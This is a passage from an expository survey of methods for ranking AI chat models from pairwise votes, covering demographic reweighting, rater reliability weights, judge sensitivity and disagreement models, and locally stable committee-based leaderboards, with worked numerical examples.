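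Comparisons on single pairs of models need even more data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version of HUMAINE and kept 15 models. It lists 14,266 votes for the largest ethnic group and 1,392 for the smallest, which gives the smallest group about 13 votes per pair of models. If two groups both preferred A to B 55% of the time and each cast 13 votes, they would show opposite majorities in 46% of cases. Counting such reversals therefore exaggerates disagreement unless the analyst subtracts the number expected by chance.

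The choice of crowd and prompts can matter more than any of these labels. Magistral Medium was among HUMAINE's top five, but the same version came last of 52 models in the global ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to Arena votes. HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information. Only 2.4% of their conversations were about technical assistance, while about 30% of Arena's prompts concern software. The two projects also differ in their raters, conversation lengths and how they ran the models, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the gap.

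To describe a population rather than a sample, Petrova and colleagues use fixed weights from census data. Each model's final score is

baseline score + (weighted average of its age adjustments + the same for ethnicity + the same for politics) / √3

where the weights are each group's share of the population. The division by √3 keeps the three sets of adjustments together on the same scale as one.

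Suppose raters under 55 put model A 50 Elo points ahead of B, while raters 55 and over put B 100 points ahead of A. The table below shows how much the result can change with the raters' age mix. The first row uses the age mix of Scale AI's users, of whom 7.4% are 55 or older. The second row is for a company with many older customers.

| Weights | Under 55 | 55 and over | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
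| As in the sample of raters | 92.6% | 7.4% | +39 points |
| As among the company's customers | 60% | 40% | −10 points |

The order reverses even though no rater has changed their mind. In the first row, A's lead is 0.926 × 50 − 0.074 × 100, or 39 points. B overtakes A once older people have more than a third of the weight. The company should choose B if it wants the model that would win the most votes among its customers, even though most younger customers would vote for A.

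Weights this uneven make the result less precise. Each older rater's vote has a weight of 5.4 and each younger rater's has a weight of 0.65, so 1,000 votes give about the same precision as 392 equally weighted votes, and the margin of error is 60% wider. It is better to recruit enough older raters from the start, as HUMAINE did.

Fixed weights also require deciding whose preferences the ranking should represent. A census includes people who never use AI models, and a company's customers may differ greatly from the census population. Weights can correct only for recorded labels, and Petrova and colleagues note that they left out gender, education and income. Weighting still produces a single list, which describes the average of the chosen population more accurately, but younger and older people in the example still disagree about which model is better.

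### Taste for style and general quality

Age and language are only indirect signs of what people like in an answer. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, measures tastes more directly, with a method economists use to study demand for products such as cars. In this preliminary draft, the value a user gets from an answer depends on the answer's style and on general features of the AI model, such as its scores on standard tests. Each feature has a coefficient, which is the user's taste for it and can differ across users and prompts.

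Caoui estimated the average taste for each feature and how widely tastes vary, using 85,257 English-language votes from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. The last column of the table below follows from the model's assumption that tastes have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| Feature of the answer or model | Average taste | Standard deviation between users | Share of users who like it |
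|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more points (of 100) on an index of test scores | 0.34 | 0.08 | nearly 100% |
| Longer answer | 0.69 | 1.10 | 74% |
| Table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 60% |
| More bold text | 0.10 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Emojis | 0.09 | 1.18 | 53% |

On this evidence, almost everyone prefers more capable models, but people are divided over style. Converted from log-odds to Elo, ten more points on the index of test scores add about 59 Elo points for an average user. Emojis add only 16 on average, but tastes vary widely. An answer with emojis gains about 220 points with a user whose taste for them is one standard deviation above average, and loses about 190 with a user one standard deviation below.

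The value of a capability also depends on the task. After accounting for general knowledge, models with higher coding scores did better on coding and maths prompts but worse on at least half of the writing prompts. Caoui finds that preferences for capabilities vary more between prompts than between users, while preferences for formatting, readability and tone vary more between users. If that is right, a router that uses only the prompt will handle preferences about capability better than preferences about style.

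Letting tastes differ between users improved the fit by about 0.022 in log loss per vote. This added 20 parameters to a model fitted to more than 85,000 votes, so overfitting can't explain the improvement. It is harder to tell whether these tastes last. The full data set has about 1.5 votes per user or session, and in the 2025 votes Caoui could follow a person only within one session. Someone who spends a session on related prompts may want short answers for that task and long ones the next day. The model accounts for the prompt, but it reduces each prompt to three numbers, so some differences between prompts probably show up as differences between people.

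Because there are so few repeated votes, Caoui also relies on patterns across many different pairs that identical users could not produce if they followed the model's formula for choices. Identical users who followed another formula might produce them. Length is a separate problem. Caoui points out that longer answers are often more complete, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for better answers.

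The main pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that disagreement matters most among the leading models. When one model is far more capable than another, nearly all users will rank them the same way, but the leading models often differ by only a few points, so style can easily decide a vote. Arena's style adjustment removes only the average effect of style. For bold text, that average is small compared with the differences between users, so most of the disagreement remains.

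## Weighting raters by how well they agree

*Reliability weights* are endogenous weights that give raters more influence the more they agree with the fitted ranking. They make sense when raters disagree because some of them are careless, but they can remove a minority's preferences from the ranking when raters want different things.

### Scores and weights that determine each other

Many ranking methods fit a single framework from Demange (2014), in *A Ranking Method Based on Handicaps*. Each of m raters divides points among the items, and π(i, j) is the share that rater j gives to item i. The score of item i is a weighted sum of these shares:

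r(i) = π(i, 1) × q(1) + π(i, 2) × q(2) + … + π(i, m) × q(m)

Here q(j) is the weight on rater j. The methods differ in the rule that links the weights to the scores.

| Method | Weight on rater j |
|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1/m, whatever the raters say |
| PageRank | r(j), the rater's own score as an item |
| HITS, another method for ranking web pages | proportional to the sum over items of π(i, j) × r(i) |
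| Handicap method | proportional to 1 / (the sum over items of π(i, j) / r(i)) |

In the last three methods, the scores and weights depend on each other, so they have to be found together. PageRank works only when the raters are also the items being rated, like web pages that link to each other. Its random walk settles at scores that satisfy this mutual dependence, but those scores can be badly wrong. In a ten-page example that Demange cites, seven pages link to one page, while two others link only to each other. PageRank gives those two 0.49 each and the popular page 0.005, while the handicap method gives the popular page 0.96.

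Demange proposed the handicap method, which defines an item's handicap as 1 divided by its score. The method multiplies the points a rater gives each item by that item's handicap and adds up the results. It then weights the raters so that their weighted totals are equal. A rater who gives many points to low-scoring items has a high total before weighting and therefore gets a low weight.

Suppose 60 raters give model A 80 points out of 100 and model B 20, and 40 raters do the reverse. Counting all raters equally gives A a score of 0.56 and B 0.44. Dividing 1 by each score gives handicaps of 1.79 for A and 2.27 for B. A majority rater's total is then 0.8 × 1.79 + 0.2 × 2.27 = 1.88, and a minority rater's is 2.18. Weight is inversely proportional to this total, so in the first round each majority rater gets about 16% more weight than a minority rater. This raises A's score, which changes the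 handicaps again. When the scores stop changing, A has 0.59 and each majority rater has 24% more weight than a minority rater.

The effect grows quickly when raters hold stronger views. If each camp gives its favourite 99 points, equal counting puts A at 0.60, while the handicap method puts it at 0.95 and counts one majority rater as much as 16 minority raters.

Demange argues for the method because no other method combines three properties. It ignores how many points a rater hands out in total, it gives items equal scores when all receive the same total share, and it doubles A's score relative to the others if every rater doubles A's points relative to the others. Counting all raters' shares equally lacks the third property. If two raters split their points 67–33 and 33–67, doubling A relative to B changes the splits to 80–20 and 50–50. Their average is 65–35, but doubling A's score from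 the original tie would give 67–33. The three properties are sensible requirements for dividing a budget, one of Demange's examples, but they don't protect a group that wants something different.

### A sensitivity for each rater

For pairwise votes, the usual way to compute reliability weights is to add one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, assume that

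P(rater u prefers i to j) = σ(γ(u) × (s(i) − s(j))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

All raters share the same scores s, but each has their own *sensitivity* γ. If all sensitivities are 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A rater with γ = 2 votes as if every gap between scores were twice as large, and a rater with γ = 0 picks either model with equal probability.

The formula follows from an idea psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each time a rater judges a model, they perceive its score plus a random error, and they vote for whichever model seems better. Dividing the error by γ(u) lets accuracy vary between raters. One error distribution gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and a normal distribution gives Thurstone's.

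For given scores, a rater's sensitivity γ(u) is estimated from the score gap in each pair they judged, counted as positive if they chose the higher-scored model and negative if they chose the lower-scored one. The maximum-likelihood γ(u) is the value at which the expected total of these signed gaps equals the actual total. If every gap is one unit, γ(u) is the log-odds that the rater agrees with the ranking, which is 2.2 for a rater who agrees 90% of the time, zero for 50%, and −2.2 for 10%.

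The sensitivity is also a weight, because each vote pulls on the score gap between the two models with a force of

γ(u) × (result − predicted probability)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Votes from a rater with γ = 0 therefore have no effect on the scores.

Jin and colleagues fit scores and sensitivities in turn:

1. Set every sensitivity to 1.
2. Keep the sensitivities fixed and move the scores a small step in the direction that fits the votes better. Shift the scores so that they add up to zero.
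3. Keep the scores fixed and adjust the sensitivities in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Each half of the problem has a single best solution, but the whole problem does not. Flipping the sign of every score and sensitivity reverses the ranking but leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Starting every sensitivity at 1 amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy, which can't be confirmed from the votes alone.

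### What happens to a consistent minority

In the 60–40 population from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of raters rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. If raters always voted for the model they prefer, the fitted scores would grow without limit, so suppose that each rater does so 90% of the time.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry puts model a first and model f last, 94 Elo points apart. Minority raters agree with this ranking in only 10% of their votes. If sensitivities can't be negative, the best value for these raters is zero, so the next fit uses only the majority's votes and spreads the scores much further apart.

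| Method | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Lead of a over f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 94 points |
| Weights can't be negative | 1 | 0 | about 790 points |
| Weights can be negative | 1 | −1 | about 790 points |

The order is the same in all three cases, but the weighted scores make the votes look nearly unanimous. Model a leads model f by 790 points, which on the usual scale means that a beats f in 99% of votes. In fact, a wins 90% of the majority's votes and 58% of all votes.

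If weights can be negative, each minority vote for f over a counts as a vote for a over f. Jin and colleagues allow this so that the method can handle *adversarial* raters, who try to reverse the ranking. But a person with the opposite taste casts the same votes as an adversary, so the fit treats them alike. The fit also becomes more precise, because the minority's votes count as evidence for the majority's order.

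Aiyer and Shao object to fitting a single Bradley-Terry model because it treats differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking. Weighting users by reliability makes the same assumption and also reduces the influence of those who seem noisy. In this population, the small gaps between scores in an ordinary fit might at least lead readers to suspect that opinion is divided, but the weighted fit removes that sign of disagreement.

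A group can lose its influence even if its preferences aren't the exact reverse of the majority's. In the earlier A, B, C population, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B ahead of A by 5.5 points and C far behind. The table shows the best-fitting sensitivity for each group given those scores, if every rater votes once on each pair and always picks the model they prefer.

| Share of raters | Order | Best sensitivity |
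|---|---|---|
| 54% | A B C | 3.1 |
| 26% | B A C | no upper limit |
| 10% | B C A | 0.02 |
| 10% | C B A | −3.1, or 0 if it can't be negative |

A fifth of the raters have lost nearly all their influence, or have had their votes reversed. The raters with the order B, A, C get the highest weight because they agree with the fitted order on every pair, including the close result between A and B, where most raters disagree with them. If the votes had put A narrowly ahead, the method would have treated the 54% as perfectly reliable. Real software limits extreme weights, but it still measures raters against a ranking that their own votes helped to produce.

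### Where such weights improve a ranking

There is a good case for weighting raters by reliability when the question has a right answer. Suppose that 60% of raters pick the better model 90% of the time, while the other 40% choose at random without reading the answers. With equal weights, the better model wins 74% of votes. The random votes pull every result towards 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking is still correct if each pair gets the same number of votes and there are enough votes overall. But when two models are close, keeping the random votes means collecting about two-thirds more votes to reach the same certainty as discarding them. Careless raters can do more damage if they share a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer.

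Jin and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 20 items and nine raters, three of them much more accurate than the other six. In the simulations with the most votes per rater, the correlation between the fitted and true orders (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match) was 0.77 for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 0.85 for the version with rater sensitivities. When all nine raters were equally accurate, the methods performed almost identically.

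To test their method with real people, Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers which of two countries had the larger population. Each worker judged 16 pairs drawn from 15 countries. They also used 12,728 comparisons of how difficult English texts were to read. Their method outperformed the existing ones on both datasets. They chose country populations over film rankings because film rankings depend on personal preference. Many votes on AI models do too, so the result may not carry over to a leaderboard of those models.

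*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. The rater votes according to the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each vote followed the Bradley-Terry model and using those probabilities as weights to update the AI models' scores and each rater's q.

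For example, suppose a rater has q = 0.8 and the ranking gives the favourite in a pair a 90% chance of winning. A vote for the favourite then has a 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 88% chance of being informed, while a vote for the other model has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 44% chance. The same person's votes therefore count about twice as much when they support the ranking.

Aczel and colleagues drew new samples of raters 10,000 times (1,000 times for HUMAINE, the Prolific study covered earlier) and recorded how often each method ranked the same model first as a reference ranking did. The image-compression votes in the table compare 28 models, and their reference ranking is an official competition leaderboard.

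| Votes | Equal weights | Weights by rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| Image compression, all raters | 75% | 99% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 24% | 61% |
| HUMAINE, chat models | 97% | 98.5% |

The gain from weighting is large for unscreened raters and tiny for raters who passed checks of their eyesight and display. Even with unscreened raters, the correlation with the whole reference order rose only from 0.837 to 0.843, so the main benefit was in picking the winner. The results support weighting as a substitute for screening, at least for image quality, which arguably has more of a right answer than chat does. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells rater-quality evaluation and funded the image-compression study.

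Raters who agreed more with the final ranking also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.72 in the unscreened group. Some raters in that group agreed less than half the time. Someone voting at random would agree about half the time, so a rater who cast many votes and agreed much less often probably had a reason, such as a different taste or a misunderstanding of the question. Aczel and colleagues instead treat everyone below half as a low-quality rater who adds noise. Because q can't fall below zero, raters who consistently disagree get about the same score as those who vote at random.

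Weights of this kind also need many votes from each person. Someone who normally agrees with the ranking 75% of the time has a 10% chance of disagreeing in at least three of their first five votes. If the gap between the two models' scores is the same in each vote, the best non-negative weight for that person is then zero, purely by chance. Aczel and colleagues reduce the problem by combining each rater's votes with a prior assumption about quality. They find that their method performs about as well as equal weights when raters cast few votes. On Arena, where most votes are the first in a session, the weights would be hard to estimate.

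The number of votes per judge matters less when the judges are AI models, because each one can compare thousands of pairs. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula as Jin and colleagues but require every sensitivity to be positive. They collected judgments of 45 models from 18 AI judges. Weighting the judges reduced the average width of the confidence intervals from 0.211 to 0.185, so the leaderboard would need fewer comparisons for the same precision.

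Xu and colleagues also selected a panel of two strong judges and six weaker ones. The estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, and the two strong judges had the highest values. The rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.83 when judges were weighted equally to 0.92 when they were weighted by sensitivity. However, the reference ranking came from applying the weighted method to all the data, so the comparison favours it.

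A fairer test used ten AI judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, and the unweighted ranking had 0.970. Part of this difference arose because weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4's score was only 0.003 above the next model's, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.2. The human ranking was also a pooled Bradley-Terry ranking, so the test shows that weighting helps AI judges reproduce the average human vote. It provides little evidence about how well the weighted ranking serves people who disagree with it.

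Xu and colleagues caution that a judge's sensitivity measures how sharply the judge responds to the fitted ranking, not objective correctness. Their model treats the judges' errors as independent, so if several AI judges favor long answers, their agreement can raise their weights.

A leaderboard's publisher can check for careless raters without measuring how well they agree with the crowd. It can screen raters in advance, as the image-compression study did, include a few questions with known answers, or repeat some pairs. In the wavering 60–40 population, raters in both camps would repeat their first vote 82% of the time, and raters who vote at random only 50% of the time. Removing raters who fail such a test removes careless people from both camps. Raters whose fitted sensitivity is clearly negative deserve a closer look before the publisher excludes them.

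### Separating sensitivity from disagreement

A single number per rater can describe someone who is careless, sharp or opposed to the ranking, but not someone who agrees about most models and consistently disagrees about a few. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for such differences. For judge k, the score of model i is

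S(k, i) = γ(k) × μ(i) + D(k, i)

Here μ is the *consensus* ranking, γ(k) is judge k's sensitivity to it, and D is the *structured disagreement*. The probability that judge k prefers one model to another is given by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to that judge's own scores.

Many combinations of μ, γ and D would give the same scores, so Yu and colleagues add rules that leave essentially only one:

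- Each judge's scores add up to zero, which removes the arbitrary starting point of a Bradley-Terry scale.
- The consensus is the plain average of the judges' scores, and the sensitivities average 1.
- The disagreement is *orthogonal* to the consensus. Multiplying each model's entry in D(k) by its consensus score and adding up the results gives zero, so D contains only what no change in γ could explain.

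In the paper's example, a coding expert and two general-purpose judges compare three answers. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Scores of each general-purpose judge | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus (average of the three judges) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
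| Disagreement of each general-purpose judge | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We find the expert's sensitivity by multiplying each of the expert's scores by the matching consensus score, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared consensus scores. This gives (0 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. The other two judges also get 1, so weighting the judges by their sensitivity to the consensus would change nothing. The disagreement term shows that the expert prefers A, but A beats B in only 31% of the pooled votes, and the consensus also puts B first. The method doesn't correct the majority's mistake, but it shows who disagrees and about what.

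The fit also alternates between judges and models, but it reapplies the rules above after every round. D is limited to a small number of patterns, one of which could describe how strongly each judge favours correct code over polished writing. Yu and colleagues choose the number of patterns by testing predictions on votes left out of the fit.

This choice also tests for structured disagreement. In 50 simulations where judges differed only in sensitivity, the procedure never added a pattern, and in 50 with structured disagreement, it always added at least one. When 10% of the votes were reversed at random, it correctly added none in 48 of 50 runs.

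On real votes, the disagreement term made more difference than the sensitivities. Yu and colleagues used four data sets, including the Chatbot Arena conversations, with 10 to 20 AI judges in each. The table shows the share of unseen judgments that each method predicted correctly.

| Data | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | With sensitivities | With sensitivities and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
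| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| The 45 models of Xu and colleagues | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Sensitivities alone added at most about one percentage point. So on three of the four data sets, the AI judges differed mainly in which models they preferred, which a reliability weight can't represent. The comparison doesn't show whether human raters differ in the same way.

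Another simulation hid the type of task from the ranking model. Three judges were good at coding and six at maths, and each chose almost at random outside their own subject. Coding made up 65% of the tasks. Model A was better at coding and Model B at maths. A won about 82% of the coding judges' votes but only 32% of the maths judges', so it won 49% overall.

When Yu and colleagues averaged the judges' underlying scores, A came first because it had a larger lead on the more common tasks. The full method ranked A first in 48 of 50 runs, the version with only sensitivities did so in 35, and ordinary Bradley-Terry never did. Whether A should come first depends on the purpose of the ranking. Averaging the scores, like averaging utility, takes into account how strong each preference is, which counting votes does not.

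A rater's estimated sensitivity to the consensus depends on which other raters are on the panel. One AI judge, GLM-4.5-Air, had both an unusually high sensitivity and unusually strong preferences of its own. When Yu and colleagues removed it from two of the data sets, another judge, whose votes had looked like pure noise, turned out to be moderately sensitive.

The method also gives limited protection against organised bias. In a stress test, Yu and colleagues added a source that cast as many votes as all the other judges combined and always favoured a fixed group of low-ranked models. On the Chatbot Arena data, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.17, compared with 0.03 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. On the largest data set, it fell to about −0.33 with every method. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the method for diagnosing disagreement and don't claim that it can certify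 a ranking against manipulation.

The mirror-image camps remain a problem too. In the wavering 60–40 population, the average of the judges' scores is one-fifth of the majority's scores, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The majority then has a sensitivity of 5, the minority has −5, and the disagreement term is zero. The consensus puts a ahead of f by about 158 points. Someone who reads only the consensus and the disagreement term would miss the conflict, which is obvious from the sensitivities. Yu and colleagues say that a judge with a negative sensitivity disagrees with the consensus or may be malicious. If the camps were equal, the average would be zero and there would be no consensus to estimate.

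The main obstacle to using this method on a public leaderboard is how few votes each person casts. In the standard version, each judge's own comparisons must link all the models, which takes at least 426 votes on a board with 427 models. A publisher could instead treat a language or age group as one judge. The disagreement term would then show which models each group rates higher than the consensus, but not disagreement within a group.

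## Giving weight to raters the list does not yet serve

Reliability weights reduce the influence of raters who disagree with the ranking. But disagreement can also be a reason to keep counting a rater's votes, since the list may not yet include a model they like. Once it does, their votes can count less, so that the remaining places go to models for raters who still like nothing on the list. These weights are still endogenous, because they depend on both the votes and the list, but they protect minority tastes instead of removing them.

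### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues judge such a list by *local stability*, a condition from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of raters prefer that model to every model on the list. The threshold is 1/k because dividing k places equally among the raters gives one place to each 1/k of them, so a larger group that agrees on a missing model has a good claim to have it included.

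The *stability ratio* measures how close a list comes to breaking this condition. It is k times the largest share of raters who prefer the same missing model to the whole list. The list is locally stable if the ratio is 1 or less.

In the 60–40 population, 60% of raters rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry top three is a, b and c. The 40% prefer f to all three, so the ratio is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the list fails. Replacing c with f reduces the ratio to 0.

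| Length of list | Ratio for the order a, b, c, d, e, f | Ratio for the order a, b, f, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The condition never restricts first place, because an objecting group would have to include more than 100% of raters. It also doesn't guarantee the 40% a place in the top two, because an objecting group would have to include more than half of raters.

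### A simplified rule

The following rule illustrates the idea but is simpler than the method of Haghtalab and colleagues. The rule assumes that the publisher knows each rater's favourite.

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry ranking to all the raters' votes and put its top model on the list.
2. Stop counting raters whose favourite is on the list.
3. Fit a new ranking to the votes of the remaining raters and add their top unlisted model.
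4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody is left, then add the other models in their original order.

In the 60–40 population, model a comes first. After that, only the 40% count, so f comes second. The full order is a, f, b, c, d, e, which is locally stable at every length.

In the earlier A, B, C population, the rule gives the same order as the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. B comes first, and the 36% of raters who like it best are no longer counted. The remaining raters are the 54% who like A best and the 10% who like C best, so A comes second and C third.

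The rule is too crude for a large leaderboard because it depends only on each rater's favourite model. A rater whose second choice is on the list keeps the same weight as one who dislikes everything on it. If a company submits several similar models, the raters who favour them may disagree only about which is best, and most of these raters will still count as unserved after one version is listed.

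### How the full method chooses a list

Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a 2020 election method by Jiang and colleagues that uses every voter's full ranking. The method builds a list from smaller committees of models, choosing each committee for the raters whom the earlier ones left unsatisfied. For a list of eight models, the committees have four, two, one and one members.

Each round has three steps:

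1. **Compute a stable lottery.** This is a random draw from a set of possible committees. If the committees have c members, then for any model, the chance that a random rater prefers it to everyone in a randomly drawn committee is at most about 1/c.
2. **Choose one committee from the lottery.** A rater counts as satisfied if the chosen committee is at least as good as about a quarter of the lottery's committees, judging each by the rater's favourite member. The method picks the committee that leaves the fewest raters unsatisfied.
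3. **Stop counting the satisfied raters.** The next round uses only the others.

A good enough committee always exists. A committee drawn at random from the lottery falls in any given rater's worst quarter at most about a quarter of the time. On average, a drawn committee therefore leaves at most a quarter of the raters unsatisfied, so at least one committee does no worse than that.

Any satisfied rater who still prefers a missing model to the whole committee also prefers it to the quarter of the lottery's committees that are no better than the chosen one. Since the lottery is stable, at most 4/c of the raters still being counted can have this preference for any one model. Adding up this bound over the rounds gives the guarantee for a list of k models.

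| Round | Committee size | Raters still counted, at most | Share of all raters who could object after this round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k/2 | all | 8/k |
| 2 | k/4 | 1/4 | 4/k |
| 3 | k/8 | 1/16 | 2/k |
| All rounds | k | | 16/k |

The stability ratio is therefore at most 16 if the method measures satisfaction exactly. In practice the method has to estimate satisfaction from votes, which raises the limit to about 19 when the allowed error is 0.01 and to 39 when it is 0.05.

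A factor of 16 gives no guarantee for lists of 16 or fewer models. On a list of ten, for example, it would allow 160% of raters to object. The proof does show that the ratio can't grow without limit as lists get longer, but evidence about a top five or top ten has to come from experiments.

Mathematicians have proved stronger results about which lists exist. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) explains a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that every election has a set of at most five candidates such that no majority of voters prefers the same outside candidate to every member. Earlier proofs needed 32 candidates and then six, according to *Winning in the Limit* (2026), and in February 2026 nobody knew whether three always suffice. The general formula behind the result implies that there is always a list of ten models for which at most about 30% of raters prefer any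 one missing model to everything on the list, though exact local stability would require 10%. These results also assume complete rankings, which leaderboards don't have.

### How many votes the method needs

The method checks whether a committee satisfies a rater by drawing other committees from the lottery and asking the rater to compare this committee's models with theirs. The number of comparisons per rater grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, but only logarithmically with the number of models on the leaderboard.

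In one simulated run, choosing five models out of 20 took 18,540 raters. The median rater made 38 comparisons and the busiest made 98. A rater could sort all 20 models with about 62 comparisons, so the method does not reduce the work much at this size. It is more useful on a leaderboard like Arena's, where sorting all 427 models would take each rater more than 3,000 comparisons.

The method must also choose which models each rater compares, based on that person's earlier answers and the list so far, so it can't use an existing set of votes such as Arena's July 2025 release. Haghtalab and colleagues leave this case for future work. Since most people on public voting sites compare models only a few times, a publisher would probably need to pay a panel of raters.

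The theory assumes that raters always vote by a fixed order. Real raters sometimes choose at random, but those who always do so would mostly drop out early, because they would seem to prefer the chosen committee about half the time, well above the threshold of one quarter.

An organised group is harder to deal with, because exact local stability requires the top ten to include any model that more than 10% of raters put first, even if all the other raters think it is the worst on the site. The publisher therefore needs to check who the raters are.

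### From committees to a ranking

A list that is stable at one length may not be stable at another. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore compute separate committees of one, two, four, eight models, and so on. The ranking starts with the model in the first committee, then adds the new members of each larger committee.

This works because anyone who prefers a missing model to every model on the list also prefers it to every model in any part of the list. For example, if the top 14 contains a stable committee of four, few people can object to the top 14. The committees of one, two and four have at most seven members in total, so they must fit within the top 14. The committee of eight may not fit, because the four committees together can take up 15 places.

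A committee's size is always more than a quarter of the length of the list that depends on it. The guarantee for rankings is therefore four times weaker than the one for committees. Its limit is about 64 instead of 16, so it provides no assurance for lists of 64 models or fewer.

The models that each committee adds can appear in any order, or as ties. If a committee adds four models in places five through eight, the difference between fifth and eighth place may mean nothing.

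Haghtalab and colleagues also try adding one model at a time and dropping satisfied raters after each addition, much like the simplified rule. This method has no strong guarantee, but it gives a complete order and did slightly better in their tests. In one run, the median rater made five comparisons, compared with 24 for the version with growing committees, but the method needed 74,150 raters instead of 39,080.

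### What a high position then means

In an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking with equal numbers of votes per pair, a higher position means a larger average share of votes. In a locally stable ranking, it may mean only that the model suits raters who are poorly served by the models above it. The simplified rule puts model f second in the 60–40 population, although f loses to every other model by 60 votes to 40 and most raters like it least. Someone who replaces model a with the next model on the list will probably be disappointed.

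A locally stable list can also leave out the best compromise. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) describes elections in which voters have different first choices but the same second choice. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite, and all ten rank model z second. A list of the ten favourites has a stability ratio of 0, since everyone's favourite is on it. But z would beat each favourite with 90% of the votes, so a company choosing one model for all its staff should choose z, which isn't on the list.

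Local stability also does not give larger groups more places. In the 60–40 population, the top five a, b, f, c, d is stable although it omits e, the minority's second choice. A stricter condition, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, would require two places for the minority and three for the majority, so the list would be a, b, c, e, f. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably check this condition for a list of k models by asking each rater to rank only k models at a time, because some pairs of populations give the same answers to all such questions but require different lists.

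### Tests on simulated raters

Haghtalab and colleagues first simulated raters whose preferences were based on several random rankings of 20 models. Each rater's ranking is a random variation on one of these central rankings, and a setting called φ controls how much it varies. At φ = 0.1, 90% of raters put their central ranking's top model first. That share falls to half at φ = 0.5 and about 11% at φ = 0.9.

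The new method produced stable committees across the sizes tested. The Bradley-Terry lists failed at many sizes when φ was 0.1 or 0.5. Listing the top model from each central ranking worked well at low φ but failed at 0.9, when most raters favoured other models.

The researchers then built a simulation from Arena's July 2025 release, using the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category's Bradley-Terry ranking served as a central ranking, and its share of the votes determined its share of the simulated raters.

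| φ | List lengths at which Bradley-Terry failed | List lengths at which either new ranking failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 and 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The category rankings show why Bradley-Terry failed at φ = 0.1. Bradley-Terry ranked the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro sixth, but the two largest categories, with about 30% of the raters, both put it first. Since 90% of these raters share their category's favourite, at least 27% of all raters preferred the preview to all five models ranked above it. The limit on such objectors is 33% for a top three, 25% for a top four and 20% for a top five, so the list failed only at lengths four and five, since a top six includes the preview.

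This failure is rather mild. The second choices of these two categories, the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, held the top two places in the Bradley-Terry ranking, so most of the raters whom the list failed could still have had their second choice. In one run, the ranking that adds one model at a time fixed the problem by putting two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top two places. Local stability depends on how many raters object, not how strongly, so satisfying it can mean giving a place to a model very similar to one already listed.

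The simulation can't show whether Arena's real raters would object to the list. Each simulated rater belongs permanently to one prompt category, while a real person may ask for both code and poems. The category rankings also come from pooled votes, so they hide any disagreement among people who write the same kind of prompt. Most importantly, Haghtalab and colleagues chose the values of φ instead of estimating them from people's votes. The result depends heavily on this choice, since Bradley-Terry fails twice when φ is 0.1 and never when it is 0.9.

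### Weighted win rate

Changing what the leaderboard rewards can also help people with unusual needs, by giving companies a reason to build models for them. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) proposes a *weighted win rate*, which multiplies the chance that users pick a model on each task by the value of that model's answer. A win with an excellent answer then counts for more than a win with a mediocre one.

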